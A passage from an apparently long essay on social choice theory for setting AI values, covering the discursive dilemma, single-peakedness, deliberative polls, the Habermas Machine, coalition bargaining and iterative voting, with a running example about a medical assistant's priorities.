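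The list gives no order of priority, so an idea's influence may depend heavily on how many principles express it. At least seven of the 75 principles concern truth, honesty or accuracy, while only one mentions autonomy. If training uses every principle equally often, the principles about honesty will determine about seven times as many comparisons as the one about autonomy. The reward model then combines the resulting choices much as it combines those of human labellers, by a method close to the Borda count. The organisers merged similar statements partly to avoid this kind of accidental weighting, but they did not ask participants how much each principle should count.

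### Public input since 2023

OpenAI has asked the public about its models' responses as well as rules. Its published *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each and explained their choices.

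OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, partly with the help of a language model. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

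People can judge a response more concretely than a principle such as honesty. But OpenAI acknowledges that its participants did not weigh trade-offs between principles. For instance, they might have judged a piece of erotica without considering children's safety. The company also did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected their views.

The study may also help fill a gap in the evidence about cycles. Each participant ranked all four responses, so no individual's ranking contains a cycle, and any majority cycle must come from disagreement between people. OpenAI has released the data, and if enough people ranked the responses to the same prompt, researchers could count how often cycles occur. The company's report gives agreement rates but no such count.

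*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also collected the reasons behind people's choices. The dataset pairs contested prompts with rubrics, which are crowdsourced lists of explicit criteria. Scores based on these rubrics predicted human rankings not used to produce them. A developer can use a rubric to see the values behind a preference, but giving each response a single score still hides any cycle.

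### Majorities that adopt contradictory duties

Voting on principles one by one can produce a contradiction, even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three voters decide by majority whether a medical assistant should have each of three duties: to answer every direct question, to tell the truth whenever it answers, and never to give a patient distressing news. Any two of these duties are compatible, but the assistant cannot fulfill all three if a patient with a terminal illness asks whether she is dying. If each voter approves a different pair, all three duties pass by two votes to one.

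| | Answer every question | Tell the truth | Never give distressing news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Voter 1 wants the assistant to break the news, voter 2 wants it to decline to answer, and voter 3 wants it to tell a comforting lie. Each policy is possible, but no assistant can carry out all three duties that the majorities adopted. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Counting approvals does not prevent it, because two of the three voters approve each duty.

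The table has the same structure as the three-group example. If we replace the duties with the claims that Autonomy is better than Benefit, Benefit better than Candour, and Candour better than Autonomy, each group accepts two claims and rejects the third, but a majority accepts each one. Grandi (2018) proves in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* that majority votes on yes-or-no questions cannot produce a contradiction exactly when the rules linking the questions can be broken down into rules about at most two questions each. Two majorities always share at least one voter, so if everybody is consistent, majorities cannot adopt two principles that contradict each other. This argument does not extend to three principles, because three majorities may have no voter in common.

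List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain a theorem, which they first proved in 2002, that extends the problem beyond majority voting. It applies when two or more people judge a list of propositions that includes two basic ones, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its denial. In the example, P is the duty to answer, Q is the duty to tell the truth, and the ban on distressing news amounts to denying "P and Q". The collective judgments must be complete (they accept each proposition or its denial), consistent, and closed under logic (they include whatever follows from them). No procedure can guarantee this while meeting three conditions:

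- **Universal domain.** The procedure accepts every combination of individual judgments that are themselves complete, consistent and closed under logic.
- **Anonymity.** Everybody's judgments have equal weight.
- **Systematicity.** The collective judgment on each proposition depends only on individual judgments about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The three-voter table is enough to prove the theorem for three people. Under anonymity and systematicity, the number of people who accept a proposition determines whether the group accepts it. If two acceptances are enough, the group accepts P, Q and the denial of "P and Q", which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the group rejects both P and the denial of "P and Q". By completeness it must then accept "P and Q", which implies P and so contradicts its rejection of P.

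Neither List and Pettit's theorem nor Arrow's follows straightforwardly from the other. List and Pettit assume systematicity, which is stronger than Arrow's independence condition, and anonymity, which is stronger than his ban on dictators, but they need no unanimity condition. Conitzer and colleagues mention both logically inconsistent conclusions and cyclical preferences as possible results of naive aggregation.

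### Priorities, packages and higher thresholds

A developer can give up systematicity by voting on some principles first and deriving the rest. If the three voters vote first on answering and truthfulness, both pass and the ban on distressing news must be dropped. If they vote first on truthfulness and the ban, the assistant may decline to answer. If they vote first on answering and the ban, it may lie. Whoever decides which principles have priority decides the outcome, as did the person who set the order of the two-round vote. List and Pettit consider this remedy promising where people can agree on what to prioritise.

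The Model Spec sets priorities differently from Prasad's stages. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule and instruction has an authority level, and that models should follow the one with the higher level when two conflict. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the safety rules prevail. If she asks the assistant to make fun of her, her request generally prevails over a default rule against abuse.

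A broad group of OpenAI staff approves changes to the document, and according to the company's 2025 report, public proposals are less likely to succeed the higher they stand in the hierarchy. The public therefore has least influence over the rules that prevail in a conflict. This is defensible where the risks are catastrophic, because people judging single responses may not consider the danger of large-scale misuse. But OpenAI could not then claim that the order of priorities came from the public. The company could ask the public to vote on that order, but majority preferences over a ranking may cycle.

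Another remedy is to vote on whole packages of principles, each of them consistent. Any winning package is then consistent, but the Condorcet cycle can return. Suppose voter 1 prefers that the assistant break the news, then decline to answer, then lie. Voter 2 ranks declining first, lying second and breaking the news third, and voter 3 ranks lying first, breaking the news second and declining third. Breaking the news then beats declining, declining beats lying, and lying beats breaking the news, each by two votes to one. If voter 3's second choice were declining instead, declining would beat both alternatives. List and Pettit give similar examples to show that the discursive dilemma and the Condorcet cycle can each occur without the other.

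Accepting or rejecting each of 75 principles also gives 2⁷⁵ possible packages, or about 4 × 10²², including inconsistent ones. In practice people could vote on only a few drafts, so whoever wrote them would have a good deal of power. Approval ballots would rule out cycles among the drafts, but the winner would again depend on how much voters had to like a draft before they approved it.

A higher threshold makes contradictions harder to adopt but leaves more questions undecided. Two-thirds of voters support each duty in the table, so a rule that required more than two-thirds would adopt none of them. The cut-off of 0.723 in Anthropic's exercise was even stricter. If a set of principles is contradictory, every consistent voter must withhold agreement from at least one of them. The shares of people withholding agreement from each principle must therefore add up to at least 100% in each opinion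 group, or 200% for the two groups together. A principle that scores 0.723 can contribute at most about 30% to this sum, which happens when 15% of each group withholds agreement. Six principles contribute at most 180%, so a contradictory set would need at least seven.

This protection was accidental, because the organisers chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's constitution. It also assumes that everybody voted on all the principles, but most participants voted on only a small part of the list. Most of the public's principles are also not strict duties like those in the table. Being as truthful as possible and being as friendly as possible are logically consistent, but they can favour different responses to the same patient, and no threshold determines which should take priority.

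A group can avoid the discursive dilemma without any of these remedies if its members' opinions have enough structure. Suppose people can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority's judgments then match those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent if that person's are. The three voters cannot line up this way, because whoever stands in the middle rejects a duty that both of the others accept. List and Pettit find this route attractive where people's views already have this structure or where people can create it. Discussion might help them create it, but the participants in Anthropic's exercise submitted statements and voted on them without discussing them together.

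## Deliberation before the vote: the Habermas Machine and deliberative polls

A voting method takes people's rankings as they are, but deliberation, a balanced discussion of the options and the reasons for them, may change those rankings before anyone votes. In the most ambitious version, which the philosopher Jon Elster described in 1986, rational discussion would lead everyone to the same preferences and leave nothing to aggregate. Large groups hardly ever become unanimous, but discussion can still remove a cycle if it leads people to see the options as points along a single line.

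### One line and its median

Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged on a line so that each person likes them less the further they lie from that person's favourite on either side. People can have different favourites, but the same line must work for everyone. With three options, this means that nobody ranks the middle option last. The preferences in the three-group example are not single-peaked. Group 1 ranks Candour last, group 2 ranks Autonomy last and group 3 ranks Benefit last, so whichever option is in the middle, one group ranks it last.

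The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities cannot cycle when preferences are single-peaked. If an odd number of people are lined up by their favourites, the middle person's favourite, M, is a Condorcet winner. Everyone whose favourite is M or further right prefers M to any option on its left, because M is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and that option. This group includes the middle person, so it is a majority. The same argument covers options to the right. If we then remove M, preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so one of them beats all the others. Repeating this step produces a complete majority ranking without a cycle.

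This solution gives up unrestricted domain but keeps Arrow's other conditions. It also removes the incentive to lie. A voter whose favourite is left of the median can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which moves the outcome further from her real favourite.

Discussion might put people on a common line by producing agreement about what the disagreement is about. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) call this *meta-agreement* in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. Participants settle on one dimension, place the options along it in the same order, and then rank them by distance from their own favourite. In a discussion of energy, they might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They can then disagree about how much to pay for clean air while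 agreeing that gas lies in the middle.

The patient's letter has a similar dimension, which is how hard the assistant should press her to reconsider. Writing the letter puts no pressure on her, explaining the consequences puts some, and arguing for treatment puts the most, so Candour lies between Autonomy and Benefit. Groups 2 and 3 already fit this line. If group 1 came to see the question the same way, it would rank Autonomy first, Candour second and Benefit third. Candour would then beat each rival by two groups to one, although no group had changed its favourite.

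### Thirteen issues in nine polls

List and colleagues tested the idea with data from nine *deliberative polls*. In such a poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups and question competing experts and policymakers. The groups' moderators don't steer them towards or away from consensus. At the end, participants answer the original questions again.

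Since large groups are rarely perfectly single-peaked, the researchers measured how close each group came. They found the line that fitted the most people and calculated

S = m/n,

where *m* is the number of people whose rankings fit that line and *n* is the size of the group. If nobody is indifferent between options, S is always at least two-thirds with three options, one-third with four and 2/15 with five. The three-group example has an S of two-thirds, the lowest possible value. The table gives averages where several polls covered the same subject:

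| Issue | Options | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policies (six Texas polls) | 4 | 48% | 60% |
| Sharing tax revenue among towns (New Haven) | 4 | 52% | 80% |
| Goals for electricity supply (three Texas polls) | 4 or 5 | 31% | 42% |
| New Haven airport | 3 | 77% | 81% |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 83% | 78% |
| British monarchy | 3 | 65% | 65% |

Across the thirteen issues, S rose by 10 percentage points on average. The gains came from the issues that had received less public attention. On the three issues that people had already debated widely, S fell slightly on average. Those three also had fewer options, which left S less room to rise, but the pattern remained after a rough adjustment for this. Riker had accepted in 1982 that a common dimension would guarantee a consistent result, but he expected people to share one only on minor issues. List and colleagues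 reply that a question can be important without having received much attention.

After discussion, agreement about the best option fell on nine of the thirteen issues. In a poll for SWEPCO, a Texas electricity company, for example, 103 of the 149 participants who named a single favourite policy initially chose wind or solar power. Afterwards, 115 of 224 chose conservation, 65 chose wind or solar, and the rest chose new fossil-fuel plants or buying electricity from elsewhere. Opinion about the best policy had become more divided, yet S had risen from 41% to 56%.

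Learning seems to explain part of the effect. For the ten issues on which the researchers could test factual knowledge, S rose by 15 points among participants who finished with high scores and by 5 points among the rest. In the Australian poll, S rose from 79% to 88% among the better informed and fell from 86% to 68% among the others. An experiment in New Haven suggests that the discussions themselves mattered. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. In each half, most or all of the rise in S on tax revenue came while that half was discussing it.

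The polls are better evidence that discussion gives opinion a common structure than that it removes cycles. Every issue had a Condorcet winner before and after the weekend, so no group began with a cycle that prevented a clear choice. The discussions often changed the winner, which was different afterwards on eight issues. The British poll also shows that a group can avoid a cycle without being close to single-peaked. Its S was slightly below that of the three-group example, which was possible because some participants were indifferent between options. But 136 of the 210 people with a single favourite initially wanted a monarchy with a more ordinary royal family, enough to make that option the winner.

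A high S limits how strong a cycle can be. Take the cycle in which Autonomy beats Benefit, Benefit beats Candour and Candour beats Autonomy, and put Benefit in the middle of the line. Anyone who prefers Candour to Autonomy and Autonomy to Benefit ranks Benefit last and so does not fit the line. Everyone who fits can therefore support at most one of those two majorities. If a fraction *s* of people do not fit, the two majorities' vote shares add up to at most 1 + *s*, and the smaller majority wins by a margin of at most *s*. When 90% of people fit the line, at least one majority in any cycle of three options has a margin of 10 points or less. In the three-group example, one-third of people do not fit and each margin is 33 points, which is exactly the limit.

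The goals for electricity supply are probably the closest match to values for an AI system. Participants ranked aims such as low cost, environmental quality and reliable supply, which have no obvious order from left to right. Discussion raised the share of people who fitted the best line, but only to 42%. A developer who holds a weekend discussion about Autonomy, Benefit and Candour should therefore expect some common structure but not count on Black's theorem.

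### Simulated discussions

Computer simulations can start with a cycle, or create one, much more easily than real polls can. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that simulated discussion tends to bring groups closer to *single-plateaued* preferences, a version of single-peakedness that allows ties. But when the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create cycles.

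In their model, people take turns to announce their rankings, and after each announcement everybody else may move towards it. A listener adopts the ranking *r* that minimises

b × d(own, r)² + (1 − b) × d(announced, r)².

Here *d* is the distance between two rankings and *b* is the listener's bias towards her own. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, repeated the simulations with 51 people and three options. No cycles remained when the bias was below 0.73. Between about 0.73 and 0.85, groups that had started without a cycle could end up with one, but only when *d* counted the pairs of options that the two rankings order differently.

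The formula explains why. Someone who disagrees with the speaker on two pairs will give up one of them only if her bias is below 0.75, while someone who disagrees on all three will do so if her bias is below about 0.83. People whose bias is between these values move only when they hear the exact opposite of their own ranking, and the discussion ends when no opposites are left. The rankings in the three-group example are one possible end point, because any two of the groups disagree on only two of the three pairs, so nobody hears an exact opposite and the cycle stays.

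Le Pira, Inturri and colleagues (2016), in *Avoiding the "Condorcet paradox" in stakeholder networks for participatory decision-making*, simulated groups of 20 to 120 stakeholders who copy one another's rankings of six options. Each simulation started with random rankings that together produced a cycle. At each step, a stakeholder might adopt a neighbour's whole ranking, but only if the two already agreed on more pairs of options than they disagreed on. The *overlap* between an individual ranking and the collective one is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. After 500 steps, the average overlap was between 0.3 and 0.6. Choosing the consistent ranking closest to the original cycle, without any interaction, gave an overlap of 0.06 to 0.15.

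This comparison overstates the benefit of discussion, because people's rankings match the collective one partly because people copy one another. The final decision may suit their original preferences no better. The program also discards any cycle that appears and continues, so the results do not show that interaction always removes cycles. In the three-group example, nobody would copy anybody, since any two groups disagree on more pairs than they agree on. Le Pira and colleagues compared one simulation with a real exercise among students at the University of Catania and found almost the same overlap, 0.57 against 0.59. But the students held similar opinions, and no cycle appeared in the exercise.

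Convergence can also depend on who speaks first. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy simulated groups of 3 to 99 people with the same kind of model. In large groups, the final collective ranking was on average about 25% of the maximum possible distance from the first speaker's original ranking, compared with about 47% for an ordinary participant's. Only the first speaker's ranking is heard before the discussion has altered it, because each later speaker has already moved towards every ranking stated before theirs.

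This advantage was much smaller when people gave their own rankings at least as much weight as the speaker's. But it often accompanied movement towards a common line, so a group may become more consistent partly because it has followed whoever spoke first. Rafiee Rad and colleagues suggest splitting people into small groups, as deliberative polls already do, and reshuffling them, which should reduce the influence of any one opening speaker.

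All these simulations leave out the exchange of reasons. Sahrani's own model partly addresses this by letting people revise both their opinions of several policies and their beliefs about where candidates stand on them. Discussion again reduced cycles and brought preferences closer to single-peakedness. Sahrani fitted the model to data from America in One Room, a large deliberation experiment. It predicted opinions better under the assumption that people give their own opinion more weight the more others trust them than under the assumption that trust depends on knowledge. Sahrani takes this to suggest that well-informed participants are not necessarily persuasive.

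### An AI mediator

The *Habermas Machine*, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces a spoken discussion with written exchanges through an AI mediator. Its name refers to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communication inspired it. It works as follows:

1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
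3. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and selects a draft.
5. Participants write critiques, and the language model uses them to draft revised statements for another round of selection.

*Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, reports that participants in a large British study rated the Habermas Machine's statements above those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the machine's statements at just over 56%, and adds that these statements included dissenting views instead of simply appealing to the majority. This modest preference for the machine's statements does not show whether the discussion removed a cycle in people's policy preferences.

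Even if participants' predicted rankings of the drafts form a cycle, the Schulze method will usually find a winner. It compares options through chains of majority victories, and a chain is only as strong as its smallest majority. One option ranks above another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than any chain back. Suppose the three priorities were drafts ranked as in the earlier profile of 23 voters, where Autonomy beat Benefit with 12 votes, Benefit beat Candour with 13 and Candour beat Autonomy with 15. The method would compare them like this:

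| Pair | Chain in favour of the winner | Chain in favour of the loser | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and Autonomy | Benefit, Candour, Autonomy: 13 | Autonomy, Benefit: 12 | Benefit |
| Benefit and Candour | Benefit, Candour: 13 | Candour, Autonomy, Benefit: 12 | Benefit |
| Candour and Autonomy | Candour, Autonomy: 15 | Autonomy, Benefit, Candour: 12 | Candour |

Benefit comes first, as it did under ranked pairs. In a three-option cycle, both methods in effect ignore the narrowest majority. When the margins are equal, as in the three-group example, every chain is equally strong and the method returns a tie.

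The Schulze method satisfies collective ordering but violates independence. If all 23 voters moved Candour to last place, none would have changed their mind about Autonomy and Benefit, yet Autonomy would now rank above Benefit because of its 12 to 11 majority. This violation matters more here than in most elections because the language model writes the options. Near-duplicate options are less of a problem, since they do not affect the Schulze method as they do the Borda count. Errors in the predicted rankings are more worrying, because the Schulze method follows pairwise majorities and is therefore less robust to such errors than the Borda count.

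A statement can also win wide support by leaving the hard question open. All three groups might endorse a draft which says that the assistant should respect the patient's decision, care about her health and tell her the truth, and that people disagree about which comes first. This draft might beat each of the three priorities in a head-to-head vote, but the developer would still not know how the assistant should respond to her request. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) treats a clear account of what a group agrees and disagrees about as a useful result, because it can help the group prepare for a vote or a negotiation. If the group then votes on which priority comes first, the Condorcet cycle could return.

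The evidence from deliberative polls does not transfer easily to the Habermas Machine. In the polls, S rose most among people who finished the weekend well informed. According to a sample description in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the machine only looks for common ground among people who are already informed and does not inform them itself. Participants may learn something from the group statement, but they do not get briefing papers or a panel of experts unless the organisers provide them separately.

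Several critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's 2025 argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. In Volpe's reading, Habermas himself did not want discussion to be structured towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's training data, target and method of aggregation each build in a view of what deliberation should achieve. He and Oleart also criticise such tools for presenting political conflict as a technical problem.

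Volpe's objection is strongest when the developer treats the winning statement as the public's final answer, and weaker when participants can reject it, publish their dissent and vote afterwards. Palomo Hernández's point is harder to avoid. A mediator that searches for the draft with the most predicted support has a different goal from the moderators of a deliberative poll, who are trained not to push for agreement. If participants' views converge after they read the mediator's statements, the developer cannot easily tell whether they found better reasons or accepted the most agreeable wording.

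The number of people who can take part also limits deliberation. *Habermolt* notes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but each participant still has to read, write and return as the discussion develops. AI representatives would remove that burden, but participants would then lose their own learning, which is the part of deliberation with the best evidence behind it.

### When the disagreement has two dimensions

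Meta-agreement prevents cycles only if people agree on a single dimension. Sahrani summarises a critique by Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello, who argue that this is more demanding than it sounds. The dimension must run between two opposed considerations that everybody understands in the same way. People who accept both considerations and care about the balance between them introduce another dimension.

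Majorities can still cycle when groups agree on two dimensions for comparing the options. In one possible map, one axis shows how far the assistant defers to the patient, the other shows how bluntly it speaks, and Autonomy, Benefit and Candour are the corners of an equilateral triangle. Group 1's ideal lies on the side between Autonomy and Benefit, slightly nearer Autonomy. Group 2's lies between Benefit and Candour, slightly nearer Benefit, and group 3's between Candour and Autonomy, slightly nearer Candour. If each group prefers whatever is closest to its ideal, the groups have exactly the rankings in the three-group example, so the majorities cycle even though the groups agree completely about the map.

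Compromise positions elsewhere on the map do not solve the problem. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a policy can generally withstand every majority challenge only if people's ideals balance around it in opposite pairs. Three people whose ideals form a triangle show why this is rare. If a policy does not lie on the side joining two people's ideals, the nearest point on that side is closer to both ideals, so those two people will vote for it. No policy lies on all three sides, so every policy can lose a majority vote to another. With three people, a stable policy exists only if their ideals lie in a straight line, and a slight change in one person's ideal can break that alignment.

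McKelvey's theorem, that a chain of majority votes can lead almost anywhere, follows from similar geometry. Two people are indifferent between a policy and its mirror image across the line through their ideals, so both will vote for a policy that stops just short of the mirror image. If three people's ideals form an equilateral triangle, three such votes can move the policy from the centre to a point about one and a half side lengths away, which leaves all three worse off than at the start. Real groups would probably notice and stop, and Mackie's argument that outcomes stay near the centre of opinion applies here too. But meta-agreement alone does not prevent the chain, so discussion would also have to make people consider later rounds when they vote.

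Organisers can avoid the chain by holding a separate vote on each dimension, where the median position wins. The result then depends on how they divide the question into dimensions. Even with a single dimension, their choice of it can change the winner. When the discussion was about how hard to press the patient, Candour lay in the middle and won. If it is about how blunt the assistant should be, from the letter to a plain account of the consequences, Benefit lies in the middle. Group 3 would then rank Candour first, Benefit second and Autonomy third, and Benefit would beat each rival by two groups to one.

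Whoever introduces the dimension, whether a moderator or a language model that drafts the first statement, can therefore choose the winner. This influence is hard to detect because the final ballots contain no cycle. A developer could check for it by starting separate groups with different framings, much as the New Haven organisers varied the order of topics. If the groups reach different winners, the framing probably decided the result.

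## Announcing intentions before the vote

Deliberation removes a cycle only if it changes what people want. A less demanding proposal is to let voters keep their preferences but tell one another how they mean to vote, see what result that would produce, and adjust their votes until they reach a result they can accept. Committees often do this, and a developer could let a panel of stakeholders do it before choosing an assistant's priorities. The evidence on whether it works comes from general voting theory, which covers elections and classroom games but not votes on AI values.

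### A chain of offers

Suppose one delegate speaks for each group in the three-group example, and any two delegates can carry the vote. Groups 1 and 2 first agree on Benefit, which is group 2's favourite and group 1's second choice. Benefit is group 3's last choice, so group 3 offers to vote with group 1 for Autonomy, which is group 1's favourite and group 3's second choice. Autonomy is group 2's last choice, so group 2 offers to vote with group 3 for Candour, which both prefer to Autonomy. Candour is group 1's last choice, so group 1 offers to vote with group 2 for Benefit again, which would restore their first agreement.

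Every offer benefits both groups that take part in it, so no agreement is safe. In game theory, the *core* is the set of outcomes that no coalition is both able and willing to overturn. In this example the core is empty. This is the Condorcet cycle in another form, because a majority will overturn an option exactly when it prefers a different one. If there are no ties, the core contains the Condorcet winner if one exists and is empty otherwise.

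Drawing lots does not produce a stable agreement either. Suppose each group values its first choice at 2, its second at 1 and its last at 0, and all three agree to give each priority a one-third chance. The expected value for each group is then 1. But groups 1 and 2 can both do better by switching to a 75% chance of Benefit and a 25% chance of Autonomy, which is worth 1.25 to group 1 and 1.5 to group 2.

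### What talk can achieve

People who say that voters can talk their way out of the paradox might have any of three results in mind.

Talking before the vote can produce a decision. If there is a deadline, whichever agreement stands at that point wins. The result then depends on timing, much as the result of the two-round vote depended on the order of the votes.

Announcing intentions can also produce a Nash equilibrium, a vote that no single voter would want to change, but this is a weak standard. Suppose there is one voter per group, each names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. If all three name the same option, nobody can change the result alone, whichever option it is. For a less artificial case, suppose the rules break ties in favour of Autonomy. When everybody names a favourite, Autonomy wins the tie. Voter 2 ranks it last, so she switches to Candour, which then wins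 by two votes to one. No single voter can improve on that result, yet voters 1 and 2 both prefer Benefit and could elect it together.

The remaining possibility, and the only one that would remove the cycle, is that talk makes the majority relation consistent. Talk can do this only by changing preferences, because the majority relation depends on what people prefer and not on how they vote. However, talk can hide a cycle without changing preferences. If group 1 keeps a promise to group 2 by submitting the ranking Benefit, Autonomy, Candour, Benefit beats both rivals by two to one on the ballots. A developer would see the same ballots if discussion had persuaded group 1 to put Benefit first.

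Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to free bargaining. The theorem covers procedures that always give the same result for the same set of rankings, whereas the result of bargaining can also depend on who speaks to whom and when.

### A classroom negotiation

Stodder (2005), in *Strategic Voting and Coalitions*, describes a game in which students try to bargain their way out of a Condorcet cycle. They play three factions on a company's board, which must decide how much the company should care about honesty, profits and government contracts. Each faction has 5 to 15 members and one vote. Their rankings have the same pattern as those in the three-group example, so the factions can be called groups 1, 2 and 3 here, with Autonomy standing for government contracts, Benefit for honesty and Candour for profits. The game has four steps:

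1. Each pair of groups meets privately, usually twice, and may promise anything.
2. Each group secretly names the option that it wants to guarantee a place in the final vote. If no two groups agree, they negotiate again.
3. The other two options face each other, and the winner meets the finalist. Every group is free to break its promises.
4. Each group scores three times the value of the option that finishes first plus twice the value of the one that finishes second. It values its favourite at 3, its second choice at 2 and its last at 1.

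Each group can score between 7 and 13 points, and the three scores always add up to 30. If everybody votes sincerely after the second step, the finalist wins. Each group therefore wants its own favourite as finalist, and some group has to accept a different finalist in return for a promise.

In one deal of the kind that Stodder saw most often, groups 2 and 3 make Candour the finalist. Group 3 promises to vote for Benefit against Autonomy in the first vote, although it prefers Autonomy. Group 2 promises to vote for Candour against Benefit in the second, although it prefers Benefit. The scores depend on who keeps their word:

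| | Final order | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their promises | Candour, Benefit, Autonomy | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Group 3 breaks its promise in the first vote | Candour, Autonomy, Benefit | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Group 2 breaks its promise in the second vote | Benefit, Candour, Autonomy | 8 | 13 | 9 |

Group 3 scores more by cheating in the first vote, whatever it expects group 2 to do later. If group 3 keeps its word, group 2 gains a point by cheating in the second vote. If group 2 had thought this through, it would not have made Candour the finalist. Stodder finds the same weakness in every possible deal, because whichever finalist the partners agree on, at least one of them can gain by cheating.

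Stodder had run the game about a dozen times. Two groups usually struck a compromise and usually broke it. The exceptions came from a small class of executive MBA students who met on Saturdays for two years and may have valued a good reputation. In all but one run, the first alliance students attempted gave both partners an opportunity to cheat. Stodder suggests that this shared vulnerability may help people trust each other. He adds that he knows of no theoretical result to support the idea and that none of his runs took place under controlled conditions.

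The scoring probably made compromise easier than it would be in a dispute about values, because a group loses only one or two points by accepting its second- or third-best order. Stodder notes that deals would be harder to strike, and less credible, if each group valued its favourite a hundred times as much as its second choice.

### Polls as announcements

The members of a large public cannot negotiate in pairs, but they can learn from an opinion poll how the others plan to vote. Researchers who work on *iterative voting* study what happens when people revise their votes after each poll.

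*Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) analyses plurality voting, where each person names one option, and all voters revise their choices at the same time after each poll. A single vote rarely matters, so in the model each voter imagines a tiny chance that every other voter will change her mind. She then chooses the ballot that is best for her in the most likely situations where it would affect the result. If people start with sincere votes, and the top two options are each at least four votes ahead of the third, then after one revision everybody backs whichever of the two she prefers and nobody wants to change again. In large random electorates, the top two nearly always have this lead. The result helps to explain *Duverger's law*, the tendency of plurality elections to become contests between two candidates.

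Polls can therefore settle a vote quickly even when majorities cycle. Suppose groups 1, 2 and 3 have 36, 34 and 30 members. The first poll puts Autonomy and Benefit ahead, so group 3 switches from Candour to Autonomy, which wins by 66 votes to 34. No single voter wants to change her vote, although 64 of the 100 people prefer Candour to Autonomy. If four people had belonged to group 3 instead of group 2, Benefit would have come last in the first poll, and Candour would have won by 64 to 36. In this example, the smallest group's second choice always wins.

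This way of reaching a decision violates independence. If Benefit had not been on the list, the original 100 people would have chosen Candour over Autonomy.

Polls can also go round in circles when majorities do not. Weigel and colleagues give an example with six voters. Two rank Autonomy first and two rank Benefit first, and all four put Candour second and value it almost as much as their favourite. The other two rank Candour first and disagree about second place. Candour is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each rival by four votes to two, and these preferences even fit a single line with Candour in the middle. The polls nevertheless repeat every three rounds:

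| Poll | Autonomy | Benefit | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After the tie in the first poll, the supporters of Autonomy and Benefit all move to Candour, while Candour's own supporters move to their second choices. Candour's supporters then return to it, so everybody votes for Candour. In the next round, the four supporters of Autonomy and Benefit go back to their favourites, and the tie reappears.

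In another six-voter example, two options take turns in the lead. Cycles can be much longer in larger electorates. A construction with 27 voters produces polls that repeat every five rounds. All these examples depend on near-ties and on voters who revise simultaneously, and Weigel and colleagues do not claim that real elections behave this way. Their results show that we cannot tell from a poll's stability whether the majority relation is consistent or contains a Condorcet cycle.

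### Polls with approval ballots

With approval ballots, a voter has to decide how far down her ranking to go, and polls can affect that decision. The political scientist Jean-François Laslier proposed a simple strategy called the *Leader Rule*. A voter approves every option that she prefers to the current leader, and approves the leader as well if she prefers it to the runner-up. If the groups of 36, 34 and 30 follow this rule, the polls never settle:

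| Poll | Autonomy | Benefit | Candour | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (favourites only) | 36 | 34 | 30 | Autonomy |
| 2 | 66 | 34 | 64 | Autonomy |
| 3 | 36 | 34 | 64 | Candour |
| 4 | 36 | 70 | 64 | Benefit |
| 5 | 66 | 70 | 30 | Benefit |
| 6 | 66 | 34 | 30 | Autonomy |

The sixth poll has the same leader and runner-up as the first, so the seventh poll repeats the second. Whoever decides how many polls to hold can choose the assistant's priority. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (Kloeckner, 2022) gives a similar example with groups of 10, 11 and 12.

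Kloeckner is more concerned with cases where a Condorcet winner exists but the polls keep missing it. In one of his examples, 12 people have these preferences:

| Voters | Preferences |
|---|---|
| 3 | Autonomy, then Benefit, then Candour |
| 1 | Autonomy, with the other two equal |
| 3 | Benefit, then Autonomy, then Candour |
| 5 | Candour, with the other two equal |

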